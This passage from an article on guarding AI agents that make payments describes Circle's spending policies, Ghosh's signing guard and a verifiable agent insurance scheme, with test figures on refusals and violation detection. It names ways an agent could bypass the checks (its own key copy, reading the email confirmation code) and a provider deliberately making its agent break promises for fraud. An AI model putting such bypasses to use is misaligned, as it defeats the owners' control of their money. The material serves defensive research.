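Some actions bypass the check. Circle's policies do not apply when someone uses an allowance granted earlier, and Ghosh's guard does not inspect messages signed outside a transaction, such as the permit in the coffee purchase. Ghosh's guard also has to hold the signing key, because an agent with its own copy could bypass the guard.

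Anyone who can change the policy can remove its protection. Circle confirms policy changes with a code sent by email, which gives no protection if the agent can read that mailbox. A trusted approval device would be safer, and using it for policy changes would be less of a burden than using it for payments because policy changes are rarer.

The limits also block some legitimate transactions. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 random harmless transactions each, and 183 of the 200 passed. Of the 17 refused, nine came after ordinary trading costs had used up the session budget, four were large trades that exceeded the limit on a single loss, and four were impossible anyway. A user who meets too many refusals may raise the limits, so a policy has to suit the wallet's normal business to stay in place.

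### Recovery through insurance

If a bad payment gets through, an insurance scheme could compensate the owner. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, the company providing an agent registers promises in a smart contract, for example that the agent will pay only listed merchants, and deposits money to back them. The agent's software records each tool call and regularly publishes a fingerprint of the records, so that later changes can be detected.

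A user who finds a broken promise files a claim and posts a small bond. The provider has three days to produce the records, and an independent verifier runs the registered rule on them. If the records show a violation or the provider doesn't supply them, the contract pays the user a fixed amount. Otherwise the provider keeps the bond.

The researchers tested the rules on three benchmarks. The rules detected at least one violation in 451 of the 709 runs that contained any (63.6%). After the researchers changed two of the benchmarks so that agents recorded information such as user consent in a structured form, the total rose to 566 (79.8%). In the 298 runs without violations, the false positive rate was 6.7% before the change and 7.4% after. In a real scheme, a false positive would make the provider pay for something its agent was allowed to do. In one false positive, the agent had emailed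 hotel details to the user's wife, whose address was in the user's request but not on the structured list.

Detection rates varied widely between benchmarks. The rules detected 93% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, but the researchers wrote some of those rules with the attack in mind, such as a ban on one phishing link that a provider writing promises in advance would not know about. In a customer-service benchmark, where violations often involved missing consent or eligibility, detection was 18% with the original records and 60% with the structured ones.

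The insurance covers only broken promises, so the owner gets nothing for a theft that breaks none. The payout is also fixed in advance and may be less than the loss. The deposit is exposed to fraud, because a provider that knows how to make its agent break a promise could do so in its own sessions and claim the money before real customers do.
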